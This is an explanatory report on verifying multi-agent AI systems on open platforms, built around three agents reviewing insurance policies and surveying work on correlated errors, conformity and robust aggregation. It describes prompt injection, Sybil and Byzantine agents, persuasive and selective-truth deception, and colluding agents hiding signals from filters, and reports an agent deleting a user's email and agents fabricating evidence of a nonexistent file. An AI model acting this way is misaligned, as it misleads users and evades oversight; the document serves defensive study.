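# Security and verification of multi-agent AI systems on open platforms

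## What open agent platforms are and what a user would need to verify

An open agent platform lets anyone publish or run AI agents, along with the tools and instructions those agents use, and no single authority governs all the participants. An agent on such a platform can find a stranger's agent in a public directory, give it part of a job, and use the reply in its own answer. The user sees only that answer. Security research on these platforms examines who did the work, with what software and on whose instructions, and how an outsider could verify this.

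### The working parts

An agent is a language model in a software loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, breaks the loop into three steps. The agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome. The model does the planning, while ordinary software turns its output into actions and feeds the results back. The loop lets an agent change its approach when a step fails, which a script with fixed steps cannot do. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

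Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when each has its own address and their outputs affect one another. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, defines them by interaction rather than by the number of models. Three agents that run on the same model therefore count as three participants, while one agent that queries its model five times and keeps the majority answer counts as one. The survey calls the agents "principals", which can confuse people who read other work in this literature. Many systems, including commercial coding tools, have an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and assembles the result. When the assembled result is a single answer or action, it is a joint decision.

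Two open standards connect the parts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an agent to tools and data sources, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) links one agent to another. An agent that receives a job over A2A will usually call its own tools over MCP. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). A year later, the project's maintainers counted 10,000 active servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, and 97 million monthly downloads of MCP developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Google published A2A in April 2025, and *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support it.

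To delegate work over A2A, an agent first fetches the other agent's "agent card", a machine-readable file that lists that agent's identity, abilities, address and login method. The card is available either at a fixed location on the publisher's website or from a registry, which is a public directory of agents, tools or skills. The delegating agent then sends a message. The remote agent normally opens a numbered task, reports the states the task passes through ("working", "input required", "completed", "failed") and returns a result. It does not have to share anything else, so the delegating agent does not learn which model it runs, what tools it called, what it has in memory or how it planned. Ghumare calls such an agent opaque. The opacity is deliberate, as the 2025 specification in A2A Protocol lists cooperation without access to internal state, memory or tools among the standard's goals.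 A firm can therefore sell an agent's work without revealing how it built the agent.

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with code, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. People share skills through registries, where attackers have published harmful ones. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its principal's instructions and the documents it reads as the same kind of text. For example, an insurer could hide an instruction in a brochure for any agent reading it to rank the insurer's policy first. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) names stolen data and unauthorised use of tools as the usual results of prompt injection.

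### Who governs the agents

A user's situation depends heavily on who controls the agents, even when the same three agents exchange the same messages. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three levels by the minimum common governance that binds any two agents in an interaction.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. A typical case is a company's internal help desk, where one agent sorts requests and others reset passwords or grant access. The organisation sets each agent's permissions, can inspect every log, and trusts the agents because it knows where they came from. Agents still misread one another and pass errors along, but users can complain to a single organisation, which can reconstruct what happened.

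Federated governance covers several organisations whose agents interact under shared rules. The participants may agree the rules among themselves, or the owner of a marketplace may set them. Reid and colleagues compare this with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which two national regulators handle routinely because a common framework binds both. In a federated system, no single organisation sees the whole system. Each keeps its own logs, and once an agent has sent data or made a commitment to another organisation, its owner cannot undo that alone. The organisations may also want different things, as a buyer and a supplier do. A user who asks for an explanation needs several firms to cooperate, although the shared rules may oblige them to.

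Open environments have no central authority, so nobody has to keep a log, answer a user's questions or compensate the user for a loss. A deployer cannot assume that it knows which principal a counterparty (an agent belonging to someone else) acts for, or even that the counterparty is an AI agent. Reid and colleagues conclude that the most reliable course is to treat every counterparty as a possible adversary, however cooperative it seems at first. They expect voluntary standards to bring some order, but describe the identity registries and reputation systems this would need as largely immature.

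The word "minimum" in their definition matters because participants outside a firm's control can join its system. A firm may build a customer-service system for human customers and classify it under singular governance, but once a customer uses an agent to communicate with it, failures from the other two levels become possible. Reid and colleagues wrote for organisations and did not analyse dealings between two consumers' agents. An individual user is in a weaker position than the deployers they have in mind, because the user has no security staff and usually no contract with the other side.

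### Systems in use

OpenClaw is the best-known open agent. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published its first version in November 2025 and gave it its present name two months later. It is free software that runs on the user's own machine, uses an outside language model and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram. Users can extend what it does by adding skills. Reid and colleagues report that it quickly became the fastest-growing project on the code-sharing site GitHub. They describe OpenClaw agents that check in to flights, work through customer-service systems and manage personal accounts on the open web, without a preset list of parties they may deal with.

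Large companies now sell similar assistants to people who would never install OpenClaw. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots, which had previously required a $100 plan, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television has dropped in price since the user bought it, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. The same day, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers (东方财富网, *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围*, 2026), though only some of them will have set up a Dot.

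Meta announced Muse on 8 September in *Introducing Muse* (2026). The agent books, buys and negotiates for its user, according to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half. Fewer people actively use it, with just over 3 million giving it at least one prompt a week a few weeks after launch, according to internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

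These numbers count people with a personal agent, so they are weak evidence of how often such agents consult strangers' agents. That still seems uncommon, at least in business. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, marketplaces and agent startups in mid-2026 and found that, outside coding, organisations rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. The supply of agents to consult is nonetheless growing. Public registries of agents exist, and agents in AI Village, a long-running experiment by the organisation Sage, have added themselves to some of them. Reid and colleagues also cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the share of public MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

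### Three reviewers and one recommendation

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to buy insurance policy A or B. The assistant's orchestrator searches a public registry and finds three outside agents whose cards list insurance reviews as a service. It sends each agent both policy documents and a summary of the user's circumstances. All three tasks end in the state "completed", and all three agents recommend policy A. The assistant tells the user that three independent reviewers prefer A.

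Every part of this already exists. Reid and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a purchasing agent picks a product-comparison tool from an open directory. They point out that if the tool skews its comparisons or quietly collects the data passing through it, there is no review board to remove it and nowhere to seek redress. The user would have to establish five things before relying on the three recommendations.

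1. Who took part. The publisher of an agent writes its card, including the line that names the organisation behind it. Three cards could belong to three consumer-advice firms, to one firm, or to the company that sells policy A. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many independent participants. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian government's summary of the Gradient report, likens it to hired users who leave fake product reviews to move a score.

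2. Whether they judged independently. Three separate firms may still rent the same model, use similar prompts and read the same comparison website. Yang and colleagues warn that shared models, context or sources can make agreement overstate the evidence. If all three reviewers took their view from one article, the user has one opinion, delivered three times.

3. Which step produced the conclusion. The preference for A may have come from the policy documents, from a reviewer's misreading of them, or from the orchestrator, if its summary of the user's needs left out something that favoured B. Each exchange can be valid on its own, Yang and colleagues note, while translation or summarising strips out the origin or purpose that a later step needs. The Department describes an experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent referred to a contact list that had never existed, and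 another created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The rest took the file as proof that the list had been real and had become corrupted, and they turned all their efforts to recovering it, although people told them repeatedly that there had never been a list.

4. Whether the stated software ran. A card may advertise a specialist system with access to current premiums. The operator could run something cheaper behind the same address, or change the software between one request and the next. A2A gives the orchestrator no view of the model or tools on the other side, so "completed" means that the remote agent reported the task as finished.

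5. Whether every agent stayed within the authority given. The user asked for advice and supplied personal details for that purpose alone. A reviewer might pass those details to an insurer or hand the work to a fourth agent that the user has never heard of, and the assistant itself might go ahead and buy the policy. Agents do overstep: Reid and colleagues mention an alignment director at Meta who watched an OpenClaw agent delete all the director's email. Consumer products guard some of these points. Dots users in the US can approve purchases through a ChatGPT wallet, as Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports. But approval of a payment covers the payment, and has no bearing on what three outside reviewers did with the user's details beforehand.

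The user still needs these checks when the recommendation looks sensible. Suppose policy A is the better buy. The seller of A could still have registered all three reviewers, which would then have recommended A whichever policy was better. The reviewers could have copied a website that happened to be right, or misread the terms of B and reached the better choice by luck. A cheaper model could have replaced the advertised one and still managed an easy comparison. A reviewer could also have given excellent advice and then sold the user's details. The user would read the same recommendation from the assistant in every case, and could not tell from it which had occurred.

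For some work this hardly matters. Reid and colleagues found two dominant patterns in business: tightly restricted agents that deal with outsiders, and agents that help staff inside the organisation. Businesses use the internal agents for tasks where the outcome matters more than the process, and where a person can review the output or, for code, a program can test it. If the code passes good tests, it makes little difference whether two agents or ten wrote it, though it still matters what else they accessed or changed while writing it. Insurance advice can't be tested this way. A policyholder learns how good a policy is when they make a claim, perhaps years later, and a user who could check the recommendation against both documents would have little need for reviewers.

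Policy A could still be the wrong choice even if all five points were verified, because three honest agents, built separately and run exactly as advertised, can each misjudge a policy. Verification would give the user a reason to put some weight on the agents' agreement, and a way to find the fault if the advice turned out to be bad.

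## How agents reach a joint decision and how much their agreement proves

There are several ways to combine three insurance reviews into one recommendation, and each leaves out something the user might have wanted to see. Suppose two reviewers initially choose policy A, while the third chooses B because A excludes flood damage and the user lives near a river.

### What each method leaves out

If the orchestrator takes a vote, A wins by two to one. The vote discards the reviewers' reasons, so the user never learns about the flood exclusion, and learns that anyone disagreed only if the assistant reports the count. Voting also counts two answers as agreement even when the reasoning behind them conflicts. One reviewer might pick A because it covers travel, while another picks A believing that neither policy does. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), which traces how language models change one another's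 answers, cites work in which surface agreement hid inconsistent reasoning.

In a debate, the agents read one another's answers and may revise their own over several rounds. The third reviewer might persuade the others by pointing out the exclusion, which is the main argument for debate. It might also adopt their answer, and the user would then hear that three reviewers prefer A without learning that they had disagreed. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) measured what the exchange adds by comparing debate with having each agent reconsider its answer alone. On exam questions where the agents had disagreed, individual accuracy was 45.9% after debate and 42.2% after reconsidering alone. Over all 4,900 questions, however, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, and debate used 57% more tokens, the units of text a model processes.

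A judging agent reads the answers and picks one, so the number of reviewers on each side no longer decides the outcome. A judge that applied the flood exclusion correctly could choose B against the majority. But the decision then depends on what persuades one model. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) tested five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, in the roles of neutral speaker, persuader and judge. The persuader could lead a judge from its own model family to endorse a false claim with high confidence.

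The length of an argument alone can sway the agent that decides for a group. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), the deciding agent became less accurate on most tasks when a single adversary's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, lost about 3 to 4 percentage points of accuracy on a test of social bias.

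An orchestrator that writes a summary can lose the most information. "The reviewers favoured A, though one raised a point about exclusions" describes the split fairly, but few readers would guess that the point was about floods. A summary can also contain a claim that no reviewer made. Voting and judging can't introduce a new answer in this way, but they also can't correct an error that all the reviewers share.

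A user who wants to know how strongly the reviewers agreed would therefore need the answers they gave before seeing one another's.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose three agents vote on a question with two possible answers. Each agent is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. The chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or 51.2%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. A majority vote is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

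A unanimous verdict is stronger evidence, because it is right 98.5% of the time. All three agents are right in 51.2% of cases and wrong in 0.8% (0.2³), so they agree in 52% of cases, and 51.2/52 is 98.5%.

Now suppose that the agents judge independently, as before, only half the time. The other half of the time, all three repeat one shared judgment, perhaps from the same comparison website, and that judgment is right 80% of the time. Each agent is as accurate as before, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

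| | Always independent | Shared judgment half the time |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | 65.6% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| Agents unanimous | 52.0% | 76.0% |
| Unanimous verdict right | 98.5% | 86.3% |
| Majority vote right | 89.6% | 84.8% |

When agents share a judgment, they agree unanimously more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the verdict is right. About one unanimous verdict in 65 is wrong when the agents judge independently, compared with about one in seven when they share a judgment half the time.

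The extra reviewers add little evidence when their recommendations are partly shared. If a reviewer is right 80% of the time, a recommendation of A is four times as likely when A is the better policy as when B is. Three independent recommendations of A multiply to a ratio of 64, but three partly shared ones reach only 6.3, the ratio of 65.6% to 10.4%. Measured by the logarithms of these ratios, which add for independent evidence, the three partly shared recommendations provide as much evidence as about one and a third independent ones.

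The result also depends on what the user believed before the votes. If A and B seemed equally likely to be better, three independent votes for A raise the probability that A is better to 98.5%. If the user had good reason to favour B and gave A only a 20% chance, the same votes raise that probability to 94%, and the partly shared votes raise it to 61%.

A small suspicion of fraud weakens the reviewers' agreement as evidence as much as frequent copying does. Suppose the user thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the seller of A registered all three reviewers (a Sybil attack), and that otherwise they are independent. With even prior odds, their unanimous verdict for A is then right 84% of the time, slightly less often than when the reviewers share a judgment half the time.

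The calculation for independent agents is a small case of the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. Under this theorem, if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. For example, three independent agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time, and their unanimous verdicts are right 23% of the time. Policy wording that misleads most readers could push a panel of reviewers below one-half accuracy, and a user couldn't tell this from the verdict.

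### How often models make the same mistakes

In the example, any two agents have an error correlation of 0.5 because they repeat a shared judgment half the time. A correlation of 0 means two agents' errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always err together. Recent measurements between real models include correlations both above and below 0.5.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. To convert this into a number of independent votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics, in which k is the number of voters and φ the average correlation:

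effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of φ = 0.39 count as about 2.2 independent votes, and three reviewers with the same correlation count as about 1.7. However many judges are added, the total can never exceed 1/φ, here about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72% of the items, whereas independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. Its unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% if the judges were independent. The answer key came from 100 human annotators per item, and some sentence pairs are ambiguous, so part of the shared error may be reasonable disagreement with the annotators. Kohli's simulation allowed for items being hard for everyone, but in the main analysis this shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall.

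Dependence also appears where the answer key is less open to dispute. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. The best single model scored 90.5%, so anyone who already knew which model was best would have got more accurate answers by using it alone.

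Forecasts are more like insurance advice, because nobody can check either when it is given. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some answers may have leaked into the models' training data, but removing the suspect questions left the average correlation almost unchanged.

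When a judgment depends on interpretation, models can agree on an answer that people don't share. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed what had gone wrong for students in 100 pieces of maths tutoring dialogue. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the diagnoses that human experts had agreed on.

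Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in a benchmark, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those questions. Neither company had publicly described any link between the two models. The paper also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models may make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

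Pairwise correlations can understate how often a whole group of agents fails together, even when every pair is measured. For example, if three agents each err on half the questions and no two agents' errors are correlated, all three may err together on a quarter of the questions or on none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, so no vote among them could have produced a correct answer to those problems. That is 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% expected from their pairwise correlations. Ambiguous labels can't explain the excess, because maths answers are either right or wrong. However, the count is small, so the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and stronger models have appeared since the paper was published in June.

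The problem is worse when three reviewers run on the same model. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions with four options. On questions where at least 80% of the answers matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were hard for it. However, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate even though its answers matched less often, so GPT-4.1's greater consistency came with no gain in accuracy. Three insurance agents that rent the same model could agree on a wrong answer in the same way, and the user would mistake this for a consensus among firms.

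### Conformity between agents

These measurements come from models that answered separately. When agents can read one another's answers, an agent may also abandon a correct answer because the rest of the group disagrees.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (September 2026), Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani tested whether this depends on who the other agents are. They gave 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) questions from nine tasks, ranging from comparing line lengths to logic puzzles. Each model saw seven peers give the same wrong answer. They measured conformity as the share of trials in which the model dropped its own answer for its peers' answer. In some conditions, a sentence in the prompt assigned the model to a group, and each peer's answer carried a group label. The groups were AI and human, the model's own family and GPT, or simply "Blue" and "Green".

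Without group labels, the models conformed in 13.3% of trials. The rate rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another group. Conformity to outsiders was lowest, at 4.2%, when the groups were distinguished by meaningless colour labels. The models had no better grounds for rejecting the wrong answer in that condition, so the lower rate doesn't mean that they were checking it more carefully.

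Soffer and colleagues then added one peer who gave the correct answer. In the classic human experiment, one such ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. With the models, an ally from the majority's own group made no significant difference. When the wrong majority came from the model's group and the ally from outside it, conformity rose to 21.4%. However, *Who Convinced Whom?* cites a 2026 experiment in which one correct dissenter sharply reduced yielding.

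Asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity in the unlabelled condition, to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects. Agents that reason at length, as the leading commercial ones do, may therefore conform less than the main results suggest. But agents on an open platform describe themselves, so a hostile agent could claim to belong to the same model family as its target.

Influence among agents doesn't reliably follow accuracy. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* recorded which agent's reasoning each model cited when it changed its verdict on a photograph of a plant. Grok-4.20-Fast was among the less accurate of the three models and changed its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases, but Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning for 324 changes to its own verdicts.

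An orchestrator can prevent direct conformity by giving each reviewer a separate task and withholding the others' answers. Reviewers can still make the same mistake if they run on the same model or rely on the same website, and these measures can't stop them from contacting one another by another route.

### How many hostile members a group can tolerate

Agents can share errors and conform to one another even when all of them are trying to answer correctly. In distributed computing, a Byzantine member is one that may do anything. For example, it could tell one reviewer that it favours A and another that it favours B, so that each counts a different majority.

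The classical result is that a group of n members can reach agreement despite f Byzantine ones only if n ≥ 3f + 1. Because the f Byzantine members may never reply, each member has to decide after hearing from n − f. But the silent members may be honest and just slow, in which case all f Byzantine members are among those that replied. That leaves n − 2f honest replies, which outnumber the f dishonest ones only if n > 3f.

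Seven agents can therefore tolerate two Byzantine members. Each agent decides after five replies, at least three of them honest. If three of the seven are Byzantine, an agent can wait for only four replies, and three of those may be false. Yang and colleagues use this case to show where the guarantee fails. Tolerating three Byzantine members requires ten agents, and a group of three can't tolerate even one. The bound applies when members can't sign their messages or can't rely on a deadline for delivery. With both signatures and deadlines, some protocols tolerate more.

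The insurance reviewers don't need to agree among themselves if the user's own orchestrator collects their answers, because it sees each vote once and nobody can show it two versions. A simple majority of honest reviewers is then enough, provided that the honest ones are right. Each honest reviewer is right 80% of the time. If one of the three reviewers always votes for the worse policy, the majority is right only when both honest reviewers are, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. The user would do better to ask just one honest reviewer.

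Even where the bound holds, the honest members can agree on something false. A Byzantine agreement protocol ensures that all honest members end with the same value, and that if they all started with the same value, they keep it. If the same misleading article has led every honest reviewer to the same wrong answer, the protocol will preserve that answer.

Applying the bound requires an upper limit on f. When one organisation governs all the agents, as in the internal claims-processing pipeline that Reid and colleagues mention, it can count them and estimate how many an attacker could take over. An open platform has no fixed count, because anyone may add agents and existing agents may start new ones during a task. Yang and colleagues point out that the hostile fraction can change as new agents join. A claim that a system withstands 30% hostile agents therefore means little until someone decides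 who counts as an agent. Researchers have hardly tested open membership. Of the 44 security evaluations in their survey, 42 kept the membership fixed, and the other two let agents create new ones only under a single administrator.

### Persuasion, deception and selective truth

The Byzantine bound also assumes that honest members keep following the protocol whatever the hostile ones say. Language models are more easily persuaded than this assumes. An honest agent that accepts a false argument will repeat it as true, so one attacker can end up with several votes.

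Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, placed one adversary in a debate among language models. The adversary used coherent, confident and misleading arguments, without the hidden instructions of a prompt injection. Overall accuracy fell by 10–40%, and consensus on wrong answers rose by more than 30%. Adding agents, adding rounds or putting simple warnings in the prompt didn't reliably help. Letting agents look up documents could make matters worse, because citations made flawed arguments seem more credible even when the retrieved material was poor. Under such an attack, the insurance user would see greater agreement just when the group had become less reliable.

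*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can notice when another agent is lying. It had agents play 100 eight-player games based on the party game Werewolf. Two players are werewolves, who secretly eliminate someone each night and pose as villagers by day. The rest are four villagers, a doctor who can protect one player a night and a seer who can inspect one player's role. During the day, the players debate and vote on whom to exile. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players rated how deceptive it seemed.

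The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. Players were right 52% of the time when judging whether a statement was deceptive. Their average suspicion was higher for the doctor (61%) than for the werewolves (53%), which suggests that an honest player with something to hide can look much like a liar.

The number of wins is a poor measure of skill at lying because the rules favour the werewolves, who remove an opponent almost every night. The paper's counts also disagree. The abstract reports 7,320 statements and a deception rate of 31% for the werewolves, while the results section reports 324 statements, of which speakers across all roles labelled 69% deceptive. The exact accuracy percentage deserves little weight, but the low accuracy fits with earlier games that Agarwal and colleagues review, in which models also lied better than they detected lies.

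Even reliable lie detection would not be enough, because an attacker can mislead a group using only true statements. *Lying with Truths* (2026) describes how colluding agents can publish true fragments, selected and ordered so that the most plausible story connecting them is false. The target encounters these fragments among ordinary information and draws the false conclusion itself. In the insurance case, one reviewer could report that insurer B received more complaints than insurer A, a second that B raised its premiums last year, and a third that a court ruled against B over a refused claim. All three statements could be true, and pass a fact-check when examined separately, even if B has five times as many customers, A raised its premiums by more, and A lost two such cases.

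Agents can also coordinate covertly. Yang and colleagues review experiments in which colluding agents hide signals in messages that look ordinary and follow the protocol. Content filters offer limited protection because each message is harmless by itself. Colluding reviewers may not need to exchange messages during the task if their operator has given them a common aim beforehand. A log that shows only innocent-looking messages, or none, therefore doesn't prove that reviewers reached their views independently. Yang and colleagues add that investigators can find it hard to tell secret coordination from the effects of a shared model, prompt or source.

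### Diverse models

An obvious reply to shared errors is to choose reviewers that run on different models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much this can achieve. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

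Making reviewers more accurate can reduce their joint errors more than making them more varied. If two reviewers are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong in 4% + 16% × ρ of cases. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces this rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and raising both reviewers' accuracy from 80% to 85% reduces the rate to 6.8%.

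Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families did little to reduce how often both accepted a false statement. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families using probes, simple classifiers that read a true-or-false judgment from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Diversity still has some value, since Chen found that a mixed group of models outperformed repeated answers from a single model when quality was equal.

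Diversity has a clearer benefit against a persuasive adversary. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) compared debates among models of one family, including an adversary, with debates that kept the adversary and added an honest peer from another family. In every setting, the added peer reduced how often agents ended up wrong on questions that all the honest agents had initially answered correctly. This seems to conflict with Soffer and colleagues' finding that a correct outsider can strengthen conformity. The difference may be that a peer in a debate can argue its case. But the researchers knew that the added peer was honest and which model it ran on, information that a user choosing from a public registry lacks.

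Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. The user asks each reviewer, in separate tasks, whether policy A is better than policy B and whether B is better than A. If two reviewers say yes to both questions, they share at least one error, whichever policy is better. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check alone could show that at least 11% were. The check exposes careless reviewers, and perhaps a bias towards saying yes, but it would miss a reviewer paid by insurer A, who would answer consistently.

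### Robust aggregation

The orchestrator could combine reviewers' answers in a way that limits the influence of hostile reviewers, instead of choosing better ones. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026), a manager agent gives each part of a task to a group of agents with the same role and merges their responses. Existing merging methods failed badly against attacks, some of which succeeded every time.

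Their replacement, SecMAS, converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the similarity of every pair. It scores each response by its similarity to a sufficiently large subset of the others and selects the highest-scoring response as the group's answer. SecMAS withstood every attack tested, including those designed specifically against it, and performed about as well as the older methods when there was no attack. Wang and colleagues also proved that the selected response has at least a certain similarity to the correct one.

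The method assumes that most agents in each group are honest and that honest responses resemble one another more than they resemble hostile ones. Where anyone can register agents, an attacker can try to become the majority, and SecMAS would then select the attacker's answer. Errors shared by honest agents undermine the second assumption. If two honest reviewers have copied the same mistaken article and a third has read the policy, the rule discards the third response as the outlier. Insurance reviews may also be hard to compare this way, because two long reviews of the same documents could look very similar in meaning even though one recommends A and the other B.

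### Trust-weighted communication

The orchestrator could also give more weight to agents that have earned trust. If the reviewers are independent and the user knows how accurate each one is, the best weight for a vote is the logarithm of that reviewer's odds of being right. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. One who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1, and three such reviewers who agree have combined odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1. The 80% reviewer should therefore outvote the three 60% reviewers, although a simple majority vote would side with the three.

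Even good weights can't make agents' votes independent. Kohli tried accuracy-weighted voting and a standard statistical method for combining unreliable judges, and neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the correct answers. Agents may also fail to apply sensible weights on their own. *Who Convinced Whom?* cites work in which self-organising teams failed to give known experts more influence, although explicit reliability rankings could redirect influence.

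Most users don't know how accurate the reviewers are, so trust-weighted systems estimate accuracy from past interactions or from features of the messages. Yang and colleagues note that such defences depend on stable identities, a limit on the number of faulty members, and the ability to observe what agents do. An agent can behave well until an important decision, or return under a new name after a bad one. Lowering its weight afterwards limits its future influence but doesn't remove false claims that others have already stored or acted on. Accuracy is even harder to estimate for insurance reviewers because outcomes take a long time to arrive.

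## How people check a group of agents, and whether other agents can check for them

The insurance user sees one line, "three independent reviewers prefer A", and perhaps a short summary of the reasons. The orchestrator could also show the reviewers' full replies, but not how the reviewers reached them, because A2A lets remote agents keep that private. The user could still check the recommendation by reading both policies, but that might take an evening, and they asked the agents to avoid that work.

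People can believe an AI answer without being able to check it. Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues surveyed 23 people at a German campus for *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025). Participants' belief that an AI solution was right exceeded its correctness by up to 81 percentage points and their ability to verify it by up to 17 points. These are the widest gaps in a very small pilot, so they are weak evidence of the typical gap.

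### One person against three agents

*Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) put 127 people from the UK and US into a group chat with three agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Each person judged one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and one question of values, such as whether restaurant customers must always tip. They rated their opinion from −50 (strongly oppose) to +50 (strongly support) and their confidence from 0 to 100. The agents then posted four rounds of messages, and participants updated both ratings after each round.

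In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant's first opinion. In the minority condition, one agent opposed it and two supported it. The gradual condition began like the minority condition, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth. The first three rows below are calculated from the coefficients of Lee and Lee's statistical model, averaged over the four rounds.

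| | Majority (41 people) | Minority (43) | Gradual (43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from first opinion, value question | 11 points | 11 points | 11 points |
| Distance from first opinion, factual question | 31 points | 24 points | 18 points |
| Net movement against first opinion, factual question | 12 points | 13 points | 3 points |
| Moved only against first opinion, factual question | 24% | 33% | 19% |
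| Moved only further in its favour, factual question | 17% | 14% | 19% |
| Moved both ways, factual question | 59% | 53% | 63% |

The arrangement of the agents made no difference to how far people's views shifted on questions of value. On factual questions, unanimous opposition (the majority condition) had the largest effect. Lee and Lee report effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, where 0.8 is conventionally large. The majority condition exceeded the gradual condition by 0.68 after the first round and 1.04 after the last. It reliably exceeded the minority condition only after the third and fourth rounds, by 0.67 and 0.75.

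Much of this movement wasn't towards the agents' position. Of the 41 people who faced a unanimous group on a factual question, 10 moved steadily towards the group's position, 7 moved steadily away and 24 moved in both directions. Net movement was about the same with three opponents as with one, and no difference in net movement between conditions was statistically reliable.

The groups were small enough for chance to affect the results. The minority and gradual conditions were identical for the first two rounds, yet the model's estimates of their net movements differ by about 11 points after the first round.

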